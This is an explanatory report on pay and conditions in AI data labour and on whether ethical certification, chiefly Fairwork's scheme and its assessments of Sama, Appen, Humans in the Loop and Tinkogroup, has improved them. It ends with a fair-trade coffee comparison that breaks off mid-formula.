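# Could ethical certification of AI data labour improve conditions?

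## What is AI data labour, and what would a certificate have to achieve?

AI data labour is paid human work that produces or checks data for artificial intelligence systems. People label photographs, transcribe recordings, remove violent posts, write example answers for chatbots and grade the chatbots' answers. AI developers buy much of this work from outside companies, which recruit in Kenya, Egypt, Peru, the United States and many other countries. Nobody has published a reliable count of the workers. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, cites a business estimate that the market was worth $3.77 billion in 2024 and would reach $17.10 billion by 2030.

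Low pay and insecure terms are common in AI data work. One proposed remedy is certification, which is already used for coffee, clothing and timber. An outside body inspects a producer and grants it a mark, so buyers who care about working conditions can choose certified producers. Whether this could work for data depends on how companies organise the work and where the money goes as it passes from the AI developer to the worker.

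### An annotation task and a feedback task

Tattle, a civic-technology organisation in India, builds datasets for tools that filter online abuse. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, describe its list of slurs, which held more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English when they studied it in 2024. A contributor takes one word and fills in its row of a shared spreadsheet, recording how severe the slur is, whether people also use it casually, what makes it harmful, and which categories it belongs to (such as caste, religion, gender or body shaming). Tattle's contributors work in small groups and discuss their entries, which is unusual. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes more typical commercial orders, such as labelling 100 photographs or marking the objects in an hours-long video. All of this work is annotation,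 in which a person looks at an item, makes a judgement and records a label.

Feedback labour starts from something a machine has produced. Workers rate, rank, correct or write answers, and developers use the results to train or test a model. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes a simple example from Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for a company called Telus. Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm and shows Gill the results side by side. Gill ranks the two sets by how well they meet the user's need and by the quality of the pages. Chatbot raters do much the same with written answers. A former worker on the platform Outlier recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

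Content moderation also counts as AI data labour, because moderators' decisions shape the text that developers later collect and can be used to train automatic filters. It carries risks that labelling photographs of street signs does not. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a former moderator who read up to 700 sexually explicit and violent texts a day.

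### From the lead firm to the worker

Google's rating work passes through several companies before it reaches a worker. Google is the lead firm, the company that commissions the data work and uses the result. It buys from a vendor, a company that supplies data work through its own staff or a platform of freelancers. The vendor is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself, and others are employed by at least seven subcontractors acting as staffing firms, so two people can do the same Google task on different terms. A rater employed through the subcontractor Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of having no holiday pay, sick time or paid leave, all of which GlobalLogic's own employees received. The two organisations suspect that the arrangement lets GlobalLogic make its subcontractors bid against each other on labour costs.

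Microsoft runs its own task system, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), but workers enter through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen and OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support. A worker interviewed by Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) in *Data Work in Egypt* said that payment goes from UHRS to Clickworker, stays there for 39 days, moves to PayPal and then waits until the start of the next month before it reaches the worker's card.

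Tubaro argues that these chains explain why conditions are poor at conventional outsourcing companies as well as on freelance platforms. Outsourcing lets AI developers benefit from the work without managing the workers or setting their wages, while competition between suppliers pushes pay down whatever the workers' employment status. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), the Dutch research centre SOMO counted at least 30 suppliers working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It also recorded accusations that several of them paid less than the minimum wage, dismissed workers unfairly or obstructed those who tried to organise. SOMO had to investigate to identify the suppliers because lead firms do not usually disclose which ones they use, as Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* points out.

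Vendors sell this labour in three different markets. One is staffed sites, such as Sama's delivery centres in Kenya and Uganda, where people work for an employer, usually in a building and on a payroll. Having an employer does not guarantee good treatment. Fairwork (2025), in a report on Sama, notes that workers at outsourcing companies including Sama and Teleperformance have alleged unfair dismissal, harm to their mental health and conditions associated with a risk of forced labour. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes short contracts and missing written terms across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

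Open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Clickworker have no work site. Anyone who passes registration can take tasks from home. These workers are usually self-employed and paid by the task, and they compete for work with people all over the world. AFP reported on a worker in Colombia who earned between 5 and 25 US cents a task and used five platforms.

AI data labour also includes a market for experts, which has grown because better models need more knowledgeable reviewers. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to write difficult prompts and judge the answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports top rates of $150 an hour or more but also describes these workers as expendable, so well-paid work can still be insecure.

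### Pay and conditions

The broadest comparison of online work platforms comes from Fairwork (2025), a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, which gave 16 platforms a score out of ten. Only four (ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated) received the point for ensuring that most workers earn at least the local minimum wage.

A missing point does not prove a breach, because Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks reliable evidence. A platform also cannot earn the minimum-wage point without first earning the one for paying on time and for all completed work. Appen supplied evidence of a minimum-wage policy but lost the point under that second rule. So "4 of 16" may understate the number of platforms that pay the minimum. But it probably makes pay in AI data labour look better than it is, because none of the four is mainly a data-labelling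 business. Translated sells translation, and the other three are general freelance marketplaces. Among the platforms better known for data work, Prolific scored 5, Appen 3, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1, and Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers 0.

Fairwork also surveyed 776 platform workers in 100 countries, though it does not present them as a representative sample. Among them, 31.2% had experienced non-payment, 38% had experienced late payment, and only 35% felt secure about their platform earnings all or most of the time. One Appen worker in Peru, whom Fairwork calls Alejandra, aimed to earn $10 to $15 in a day of six to nine hours, but some days she made $1 to $3. In September 2024, the morning after she had reached her daily limit of $30, she found that a client's platform had deactivated her account, and four months later she still did not know why.

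Data workers in the United States earn more but face similar kinds of problems. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers there between April and July 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The wage figure also leaves out unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time without tasks, and 53% were not paid for the tests that qualify a worker for a job.

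A worker on the median wage who also waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour. That is above the federal minimum wage of $7.25 but below the $13.75 minimum in Missouri, where Gill lives, at the time of the survey. Only 22 respondents had worked out their pay with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. In addition, 31% of respondents had been suspended, nearly always without pay.

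Raymond and colleagues found that platform workers in Egypt earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, against a national minimum wage of about $147. But the respondents spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms and averaged $1.22 an hour, while the minimum wage comes to roughly 73 cents an hour over a full-time month of some 200 hours. The average worker in the survey therefore earned more than the legal minimum by the hour but far less by the month. Earnings varied widely, and nearly half of those who reported the previous month's earnings had made less than $30, but the main problem seems to be a shortage of steady work. Three-quarters of respondents said they depended on platforms to pay their bills.

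Complaints about AI data work have recently come to include surveillance as well as pay. On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI, the company behind Outlier. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, who write prompts and rank answers for customers that include Meta, OpenAI and Google. The complaints allege that Scale AI breaches European data protection law by tracking these workers invasively and making them pass biometric identity checks before they can earn. Scale AI rejects this, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). A week after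 the filing, Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) noted that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

### What a certificate certifies

Standards, audits, ratings and certification are different things, though people often use the terms loosely. A standard is the written list of conditions that a workplace or supply chain must meet. An audit is an inspection that checks conditions against that list. A rating is a score for performance against a standard, such as Clickworker's 1 out of 10, and a company receives one whether or not it passes. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a company has met that body's requirements, usually with a mark that the company may display. Fairwork, which publishes the ratings above, also certifies companies.

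Most labour standards contain a wage floor. The minimum wage, the lowest pay the law allows, protects only employees in many countries, which leaves out a large part of this workforce. In the United States, for example, independent contractors have no right to it. A living wage covers a basic but decent life for a worker and dependants, and is often higher than the legal minimum. Both suit factory jobs better than data work because they depend on knowing how many hours a person worked, and a living wage is normally calculated for a full working week. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues treat both wages as minimum standards, and describe Tattle's difficulty in deciding what more it owed to contributors whose expertise made the dataset possible.

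A buyer needs outside proof of working conditions because the finished data do not show them. A dataset is a file of items and labels, perhaps with a time and a worker number attached. The entry "severe, caste-based" reads the same whether the person who typed it earned $1 that hour or $20. A lead firm can test the accuracy of labels by checking a sample against known answers, but no test of the file will reveal what the worker earned. Economists call something like this a credence quality, one that the buyer cannot verify even after using the product. Worker records may not settle the matter either. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, so the registered worker may not be the person doing the work.

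A lead firm that sets both the price of a task and the time allowed for it has a fair idea of the hourly pay it makes possible. One Digitive rater remembered the manager in charge of rating projects for Google telling the raters to get their times down or lose their jobs. But the lead firm may not know how much of the price the vendor and the staffing firms kept, or how many hours went unpaid. A good certificate would provide that information, but it would not by itself change the price or the time limit.

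### Four links between a certificate and higher pay

For certification to raise a data worker's pay, four things have to hold together:

1. The standard requires more than the vendor already does.
2. The audit detects a vendor that falls short.
3. A buyer pays extra for certified work, or refuses to buy any other kind.
4. The money reaches the worker.

If any of the four conditions fails, pay stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds in seven cases out of ten and that they are independent. All four then hold in 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of cases. In practice they are surely not independent, since a buyer who insists on certified labour can also insist on a serious audit. Still, a scheme can be likely to meet each condition and fail more often than it succeeds.

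A minimum-wage clause can easily require nothing new. The average worker in the Egyptian survey already earned more than the hourly minimum, so a certificate guaranteeing that minimum would not have changed their income. In the United States, at a median wage of $15, many vendors would have met a clause that counted only paid hours, but some of them would have failed one that also counted waiting and testing. How a standard counts time may well matter more than the rate it sets. A wage floor is irrelevant to a lawyer earning $150 an hour, for whom clauses on notice, suspension and appeal would be useful.

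How well an auditor can detect poor conditions depends heavily on the kind of vendor. At a delivery centre in Kenya, an auditor can compare the payroll with bank transfers and talk to staff away from their managers. A platform whose workers are at home in a hundred countries has no such site to visit, so the auditor has to rely on terms of service, surveys and whatever records the platform hands over. Terms of service are the easiest of these to improve. Three of the four platforms that earned Fairwork's minimum-wage point had adopted minimum-wage policies after discussions with its researchers. Terawork's policy gave workers the right to report clients who offered too little and set penalties for those clients. Such a policy may well help workers, but it is weaker evidence than a record of what they earned. Workers also have reasons to keep quiet, including non-disclosure agreements and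 fear of being suspended without explanation.

Better terms for workers cost money, so a vendor that starts paying for waiting time must either charge a premium (the extra price a buyer pays because a product or service is certified) or accept a smaller profit. A buyer can also require certification in the contract without paying more, which leaves the vendor to cover the cost. The scheme fails when a buyer neither pays a premium nor requires certification, whatever it says publicly, and moves the order to a cheaper supplier. This is not hard in a market with at least 30 intermediaries.

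The last link runs from the buyer's payment to the worker's bank account. A Digitive rater is three contracts away from Google, and each company in between can keep part of a premium. Payment systems can take or delay some of the rest. Raymond and colleagues found that 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their platform earnings into Egypt. A higher rate per task also doesn't guarantee a higher income, because better rates on an open platform attract more people, and each may then find fewer tasks. Alejandra often saw alerts for tasks that were gone by the time she reached her computer.

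Fair treatment might also produce better data, as supporters of certification sometimes argue, but that claim needs its own evidence, from comparisons of the work people produce under different terms. More than half of the US respondents who had to meet average time targets said the targets were often too short to complete a task accurately. But this is the workers' own judgement, and it concerns time rather than wages. A vendor could change one without the other, for example by raising pay by a third and keeping the five-minute limit. All four links could therefore hold, and workers could be visibly better off, without any change in the labels.

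## What certification exists for AI data work, and what has it changed?

The main certification scheme for AI data labour began as a six-page proposal, *A FairWork Foundation* (Graham, 2017), for a body that would do for online labour roughly what Fairtrade does for coffee. Mark Graham, an internet geographer at Oxford, aimed it at lead firms because people who use a search engine cannot see who worked on it and so cannot press for better treatment of those workers. A lead firm that wanted the mark would pay a licence fee and open its chain of vendors to inspection. Workers in the chain would earn at least a living wage, calculated for where they lived.

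Lead firms would also have paid a premium into three collective funds. Groups of workers would decide how to spend the first, perhaps on childcare or a computer repair clinic. The second would help workers build their own online platforms, and the third would support a rating system that let people carry their reputation between platforms. Certification would do little about companies that behaved badly and never applied, so Graham proposed FairWiki, an open website where workers and activists would document bad employers and link them to the lead firms they supplied.

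Fairwork, which Graham founded, began publishing ratings in 2018. It added certification later, reasoning that ratings make conditions visible but do not by themselves change how companies buy. The current scheme keeps the 2017 proposal's focus on lead firms and its living wage, but not its premium or three funds, so workers gain only if a vendor or lead firm directly changes their wages or terms. Fairwork also runs Audit Watch, a website closely resembling FairWiki, where workers and insiders can report on labour practices in AI supply chains.

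### Fairwork's certification rules

As of late November 2026, according to Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI*, the certificate goes to a lead firm and covers a defined project or body of contracted work, which is not normally everything the firm does. An AI developer with five vendors could therefore certify one moderation contract and leave its work with the other four uncertified. To limit this, Fairwork rejects scopes that are too narrow for a credible assessment and requires every use of the mark to state the level, scope and period of validity.

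The lead firm must be able to identify the vendors that do the work and have enough leverage to make them cooperate. It must also agree to let Fairwork contact workers. Certification cannot go ahead if a vendor refuses access or someone obstructs contact with workers.

The standard has five principles, and Fairwork divides each into a basic threshold and a higher one:

| Principle | Basic threshold | Higher threshold |
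|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | Local minimum wage | Local living wage |
| Fair conditions | Safe working conditions | Paid leave and a safety net |
| Fair contracts | Decent contracts | Secure and continuous work |
| Fair management | Fair treatment and due process | Clear systems for data, explanations and appeals |
| Fair representation | Freedom of association and a collective voice | Democratic governance and collective bargaining |

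Fairwork gives a vendor one point for each threshold it meets, but awards the second point under a principle only if the vendor has earned the first. The detailed criteria have become stricter over time. In an assessment of the Estonian vendor Tinkogroup, Fairwork (2026) defined working time to include compulsory training, eligibility tests and waiting that the worker cannot control. A minimum-wage clause that used this definition would cover many of the unpaid hours that American data workers reported.

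Fairwork collects three kinds of evidence. It uses desk research to establish the law and local wage benchmarks. Managers give interviews and supply contracts, payroll and grievance records. Workers testify anonymously and voluntarily, and the companies must promise not to retaliate. Fairwork may not base any decision on only one kind of evidence. It estimates that the stages up to the agreed findings take 23 to 40 weeks if they run one after another.

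A lead firm that completes this process earns the first of two levels, Fairwork Onboard, which lasts 12 months. The firm must accept the findings and agree to a corrective action plan, a dated list of changes, but it doesn't have to make the changes before earning the level. A company can therefore display the Onboard badge on its website while most of the problems the assessors found remain. Fairwork is open about this and calls the level transitional, but a customer who sees only the badge may well assume the changes have been made.

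For the higher level, Fairwork Endorsed, the lead firm must have carried out the agreed changes and remedied the harms, and Fairwork must have verified the result with evidence from workers. The endorsement has no fixed term and stays valid "as long as progress is made". The public rules give no minimum score, so it is hard to tell from the mark alone whether the workers on a project earn a living wage.

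The full report would settle that, but Fairwork publishes it only if the parties have agreed. Otherwise, outsiders learn just the level, scope and dates.

Older Fairwork pages describe the same two badges differently, so the date of the rules matters. In one passage of Fairwork's *Certification Pathways*, a firm receives Onboard after an initial discovery stage, before the main audit, but in another it must first complete the audit and an action plan. Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*, as it stood in August 2026, offered Onboard to firms that chose a one-off audit. According to an older set of answers from Fairwork, the certificate reflected the lead firm's full AI supply chain. The November rules are clearer about the order of steps but allow a narrower scope.

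According to the same older answers, certification is a paid service, priced by the number of vendors, their locations and the depth of the work. Sama and Tinkogroup, by contrast, paid nothing towards their assessments. Fairwork is a non-profit and says it has no commercial stake in any outcome. Still, a certifier that depends on fees from the firms it certifies may be less independent than a university project with a government grant.

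No lead firm appears to hold either level yet. Fairwork names none on its certification site, and no AI developer seems to have announced an award. Publication is optional, so a firm could be certified without outsiders knowing, though a company that had paid for certification would have little reason to hide it. Fairwork's two case studies, Sama and Humans in the Loop, are vendors it rated, so there is no evidence yet about what certifying a lead firm does. The available evidence concerns what vendors change when Fairwork assesses them, which is useful but only a partial substitute because it leaves out the buyer.

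### B Corp status and the Partnership on AI guidelines

Sama and Humans in the Loop are also certified as B Corps, an older and much broader certification that the non-profit B Lab awards for overall social and environmental performance. For years a company qualified by scoring at least 80 out of 200 points on an assessment of its governance and its effects on workers, customers, communities and the environment, and by writing a commitment to these groups into its legal structure. Because the points were added together, a company could make up for weak labour practices with strengths elsewhere. B Lab published new standards in 2025 that replace the total with minimum requirements in seven areas, including fair work and human rights.

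Research in 2023 showed that the older mark, B Corp certification, guaranteed little about data work. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) describes Sama as the first AI data annotation company to become a B Corp, and its ethical reputation as a significant factor in attracting investors and clients. In the first round of research, Sama appeared to meet none of Fairwork's ten thresholds.

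The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI developers and civil society groups, takes another approach. Its data enrichment sourcing guidelines, from 2022, are advice to the teams that commission data work. They ask a team to:

- choose a suitable payment model and pay every worker above the local living wage;
- run a pilot before the full project;
- pick workers suited to the task;
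- give them tested instructions or training;
- keep open a regular channel of communication with them.

The pilot is important because it shows how long a task takes, which a buyer needs to know to turn an hourly wage into a fair price per item. But the guidelines are voluntary and come with no outside audit or certification mark, so even a company that adopts them sincerely has no independent proof to show a sceptical customer.

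### Sama in 2023 and 2025

Sama is the only AI data vendor that Fairwork has assessed twice under these principles, so it is the best available test of whether improvements last. Sama requested the first assessment. The researchers visited two of its centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda, and held 46 interviews. They reached some workers through the company and others without its knowledge.

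Cant and colleagues found that some workers stayed on unpaid after their shifts to meet targets, and one reported weeks of 60 hours or more. Sama had promised a living wage but treated the figure as a guideline, so pay could be well below it. Many people worked on one- or three-month contracts, some for years. When a contract ended, they might go onto "the bench", waiting without pay in the hope of a new one. A woman whom the report calls Abbo had seen her daily target rise from 500 tasks to 800. When she was interviewed, she had received no overtime pay for three months.

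The researchers presented these findings to Sama in August 2023. By December the company had made or promised 24 changes, and its score had risen from 0 to 5, with both points for pay, both for conditions and one for contracts. The most valuable change was a commitment to raise base salaries to a living wage from 1 September. Fairwork put the increase at up to 15% for about 4,000 workers, but the report gives no average.

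Sama's five-point gain in about four months needs careful reading because some of the points were for policies that had only just come in. For example, it earned the contracts point with a new policy of offering 12-month contracts by default, with exceptions that depended on its clients. But the researchers gave no points for management, where they had heard of bullying and sexual harassment, on the grounds that only another assessment could show whether the new training had changed anything.

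That second assessment, by Fairwork (2025), gave Sama 3 out of 10. Sama agreed to take part but did not allow site visits or a survey of its whole workforce, so Fairwork found 32 current and recent workers through unions, worker organisations, other contacts and a public call on social media. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments from 2023. Under the certification rules of late 2026, refusing this access could have stopped the process.

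Sama's fall from 5 to 3 seems more likely to reflect an overly generous first score than worse conditions. Fairwork had stopped giving points for promises that had not yet produced concrete improvements. It also had less access, and so less evidence on which to award points. It reached workers through a public call about working conditions rather than through the employer, and people who answer such a call may be more dissatisfied than those the employer invites.

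Some improvements had lasted. Contracts now ran at least as long as the projects people worked on, which Fairwork called a significant improvement, and Sama had stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software. But 12-month contracts were still not the default, nobody had a permanent contract, and workers were still benched between projects without pay. One worker, called David in the report, had been on a series of fixed-term contracts since 2021.

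Unpaid overtime had also returned, or had never stopped, despite Sama's 2023 measures to end it. In 2025 workers described compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and corrections to earlier tasks that could fall outside their paid hours. Sama responded by rewriting its overtime policy to count such activities as paid time, and Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum-wage point. That may be a reasonable scoring decision, but an overtime policy had already failed to solve the problem.

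### Sama's pay rises and the living-wage dispute

In August 2025 Sama raised the lowest salary it pays at each of its East African locations:

| Location | Old monthly floor | New monthly floor | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 30,120 shillings | 30,805 shillings | 2.3% |
| Kampala, Uganda | 877,072 shillings | 918,482 shillings | 4.7% |
| Gulu, Uganda | 819,495 shillings | 850,814 shillings | 3.8% |

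The Kenyan increase is 685 shillings, or a little over $5 a month. Consumer prices in Kenya and Uganda were rising by about 4% a year in mid-2025. If the old floors had been in place for a year, the lowest-paid workers in Kenya lost some purchasing power, those in Gulu roughly kept up, and those in Kampala gained slightly. Kenya matters most to the overall result because Sama has more than 3,000 workers there and only about 300 in Uganda. The Kampala rise may have reached very few people, since Fairwork says Sama had a centre there "until recently". Michael, a worker in the report, had received a raise and still had to borrow to cover his needs.

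Sama lost the living-wage point because Fairwork found that it had left workers' dependants out of the food costs. Sama says it calculates a living wage with the widely used Anker method, which prices a basic diet, housing and other needs for a worker's family, then divides the cost among the family's earners.

Food is usually the largest household expense in low-income settings, so leaving children's food out of a living wage calculation can lower the result substantially. In an invented example, a family of two working parents and two children spends 6,000 shillings a month per person on food and 24,000 on everything else. The family needs 48,000 shillings, so each parent has to earn 24,000. Without the children's food, the total falls to 36,000 and the "living wage" to 18,000, a quarter lower. Fairwork compared Sama's new wage floors with independent estimates that do account for dependants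 and found the floors too low.

A company can therefore say it pays a living wage and name a respected method, yet still fall short of what the method requires. Fairwork gave Sama the living-wage point in 2023, when it accepted that the new salaries followed the Anker method. An auditor has to check how a company arrived at its benchmark as well as whether its wages meet it.

### Appen's site in the Philippines

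A similar dispute arose at Appen over a different benchmark. The company's low rating as an online platform concerned freelancers, but it also employs people at a delivery centre in Imus, south of Manila. Fairwork (2025) assessed that site between September 2024 and October 2025 and gave it 4 out of 10. Appen was much more open than Sama had been in its second round. It hosted a site visit, supplied documents and helped to publicise a survey. About 1,400 data workers were employed there, and 129 of them (roughly 9%) gave valid responses. Fairwork also interviewed 14 workers.

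Appen's basic pay at Imus was about 644 pesos a day, 15% above the regional minimum of 560. Fairwork measured the living wage with a figure from the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group. Appen's managers argued that the figure was meant for a whole family, so one worker's pay should not have to match it. IBON recommended applying it to each earner because nobody could estimate how many people work in each household. Fairwork followed IBON's recommendation and did not give Appen the living-wage point.

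Both sides have a case. A family with two earners does not need each wage to cover the whole household, and the Anker method allows for that. But a single parent does, and the vendor does not know which of its workers are single parents. Whichever benchmark is right, 57% of those surveyed worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs, and only 5% never did.

Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, none of which raised pay. Content moderators gained ten extra days of paid leave a year, regular mental health check-ins and counselling. The company stopped using Time Doctor, a program that can monitor workers' screens, and stopped collecting data on trade union membership. It also set up a monthly forum that meets during paid hours and whose members elect its leaders. The forum earned Appen a point for representation, which Sama has not earned in either round.

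The changes left the main source of insecurity in place. When a client has no work to give, Appen can put people on "mandatory time off" without pay. Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, but Marites, a worker in the report, had sometimes waited months. On certain projects workers must also log eight hours of "tool time", and the clock counts them as idle after two minutes without activity. Marites and her colleagues moved each other's mice so they could go to the toilet. Neither practice is likely to end while the client's schedule and targets stay the same, and a wellness programme can do little about either.

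### Humans in the Loop and Tinkogroup

Humans in the Loop has the highest published score of the four vendors, 6 out of 10, and is the clearest example of how money can be lost before it reaches a worker. It is a small Bulgarian social enterprise that gives data work to refugees and other people affected by conflict, partly through local partner organisations. Most of its roughly 125 active workers per quarter were in Syria. Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) drew on 19 survey responses and six interviews for *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, and could not recruit workers from every partner.

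Humans in the Loop had set a minimum of 4 euros an hour, but some workers received much less after bank fees, currency conversion and taxes. One worker estimated the loss at about 25%. During the assessment, the company began asking at least a tenth of its workers each quarter how much they had received. The first check, in late 2024, found that people in some places could be losing up to 40%.

In March 2025 the company raised its minimum to 5 euros an hour and barred partners from deducting more than 10% of a worker's earnings for conversion, banking and related fees. A worker who lost 40% of the old rate kept 2.40 euros an hour. With a 10% deduction, the new rate leaves 4.50 euros, but with a 40% loss it would have left only 3 euros. So for the worst-affected workers, the limit on deductions could be worth more than the pay rise. Alyanak and colleagues report only the first check, which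 came before the limit, so it is not clear how far deductions have fallen. Still, asking workers how much money reached their accounts is an inexpensive test that other vendors could copy.

Humans in the Loop's new minimum pay is above the hourly living wage in every country where it operates. But the work is freelance and project-based, with no paid leave or guaranteed hours. The company could receive both pay points while its workers still struggled to earn enough to live on each month, much like the platform workers in Egypt.

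Tinkogroup, the most recent case, is smaller still, with about 55 independent contractors, most of them in Ukraine. Of these, 23 answered the survey, and eight of those also gave interviews. Fairwork's formal assessment ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and the company made 15 changes during that time.

Nearly all of the changes were new or revised documents. Tinkogroup adopted policies on health and safety, harassment, workers' data and long-term engagement, and it amended its contracts. Some of the new terms are useful, such as those that let workers refuse high-risk material and no longer hold them liable for work left unfinished when a contract ends. Other terms offer workers little. A contractor with three years of service can now ask for a review of their employment status, but the company does not have to agree and can withdraw the policy at any time. Tinkogroup also removed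 the right to end an engagement "for any reason" from one contract document but left it in another.

Workers earned an average of about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, almost twice the Ukrainian minimum wage but below living-wage estimates for the cities where they live. Tinkogroup agreed to review rates twice a year and dropped a 10% cap on annual increases. These changes allow future raises but don't require them.

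Fairwork did not publish a score for Tinkogroup. The report says scores may remain undisclosed, but it also describes public scores as a source of accountability in AI supply chains. Without a published score, clients cannot easily compare Tinkogroup with the other vendors, and a later assessment will have no public baseline.

### Changes to pay, policy and practice

| Assessment | Score out of 10 | Interviews and survey responses | Changes or commitments | Rise in pay rates |
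|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, 2023 | 0, then 5 | 46 interviews | 24 | Up to 15% |
| Sama, 2025 | 3 | 32 interviews | 22 | 2.3% to 4.7% on salary floors |
| Appen (Imus), 2025 | 4 | 129 responses, 14 interviews | 15 | None |
| Humans in the Loop, 2025 | 6 | 19 responses, 6 interviews | 14 | Minimum from 4 to 5 euros an hour |
| Tinkogroup, 2026 | Not published | 23 responses, 8 interviews | 15 | None |

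By Fairwork's count, the five rounds produced 90 changes and commitments. Only three raised a pay rate: Sama's salary increase in 2023, its higher pay floors in 2025 and the new minimum pay at Humans in the Loop. A few more affected how much of the agreed pay workers receive, such as Sama's overtime rules, the limit on deductions at Humans in the Loop and Tinkogroup's clearer guidance on which hours to record. The pattern looks similar across all of Fairwork's ratings, most of which are unrelated to AI. Of the 443 changes Fairwork lists as agreed to by 88 companies, 65 (about 15%) concern pay.

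The largest group of changes at the AI vendors is written policies, contract clauses and training material. These can help workers, but they cost the company little, and a company may adopt a policy without changing its daily practice, which is known as decoupling. Sama introduced a policy on freedom of association, and one of its workers told Fairwork that free speech existed "on paper but not in practice".

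Counting changes also makes progress look faster than it is, because some are counted twice. Sama's 24 changes in 2023 and its 22 in 2025 both include time off in exchange for overtime, which the company put into the policy only in 2025. Both lists also include a mention of maternity leave in the whistleblowing policy.

Fairwork could confirm far fewer changes in practice, including longer contracts at Sama, an end to screen monitoring at Sama and Appen, and Appen's forum. Sama is the only one of the four companies that Fairwork has gone back to check. Fairwork could not confirm seven of Sama's 24 commitments, so it presumably had some evidence for the other 17, or about 70%. That is a fairly good record for voluntary promises, but it covers only one company, and the unconfirmed commitments included the 12-month contracts that workers had particularly wanted.

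All four vendors chose to take part, and they are unlikely to be typical. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing companies that do data work. Of these, 19 (16%) market themselves as ethical or "impact" employers, including Sama and Humans in the Loop. These companies have more to lose from a bad report and more reason to respond to one. A vendor that competes only on price might refuse the assessment, or accept a low score and change nothing. But if a company with Sama's reputation started at zero, conditions elsewhere could be worse, and there may be more room for improvement.

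Fairwork acknowledges that its worker samples are also unrepresentative. It uses interviews to find out how a workplace runs and whether policies work as managers claim. A few dozen interviews are often enough for that, but not for estimating what share of workers worked unpaid overtime or whether that share fell between two visits.

None of the assessments had a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement Fairwork caused. Humans in the Loop had planned to raise its minimum rate before the assessment began. Sama had faced public criticism over its content moderation work since 2022, and had created an ethics committee to review new projects before the researchers arrived. Its 2023 pay rise came so soon after their findings, and addressed them so directly, that Fairwork probably deserves much of the credit. The 2025 increases of 2% to 5% in salary floors are harder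 to attribute, because prices were rising by 4% and the employer might have made them without an assessment.

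## Does the extra money reach the workers? Evidence from fair-trade coffee

Fair-trade coffee has a much longer record than certified data work, and economists have compared certified growers and their workers with uncertified ones. Buyers of fair-trade coffee must also pay a premium, a requirement that Fairwork dropped from its 2017 proposal. The first label, Max Havelaar, was launched in the Netherlands in 1988 by a church-based organisation in response to low coffee prices. By 2016 Fairtrade, the international scheme that grew out of this and similar labels, covered more than 1.6 million farmers and workers in 73 countries, according to *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022).

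### The floor price and the social premium

Buyers of fair-trade coffee must follow two price rules. First, they must pay at least a floor price per pound, or the New York market price if that is higher. Second, on top of that price, they must pay a social premium, a fixed sum per pound for projects that the growers choose democratically, such as a school, a clinic or better farm equipment.

The fair-trade floor price for Central American coffee was $1.21 a pound until June 2008 and then $1.25. Buyers also paid a social premium of 5 cents a pound until June 2007 and then 10 cents. When the market price was 61 cents, a fair-trade buyer paid $1.26, or 65 cents more than an ordinary buyer. When the market price was $1.30, which was above the floor, a fair-trade buyer paid the market price plus the social premium.

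These rules apply only to coffee bought as fair trade. A certified cooperative can offer its whole harvest on fair-trade terms, but no buyer has to accept them. The cooperative sells whatever buyers don't take on those terms at the ordinary market price, even though the same farmers grew it to the same standard. Certifying more than buyers will purchase on certified terms is called excess certification, and it explains most of what happened to the money.

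### A model of the growers' gain

de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, wrote the gain from certification as a short formula. With simpler letters than theirs, it is:

net benefit per certified pound = s × (r + max(0, f − m)) − c

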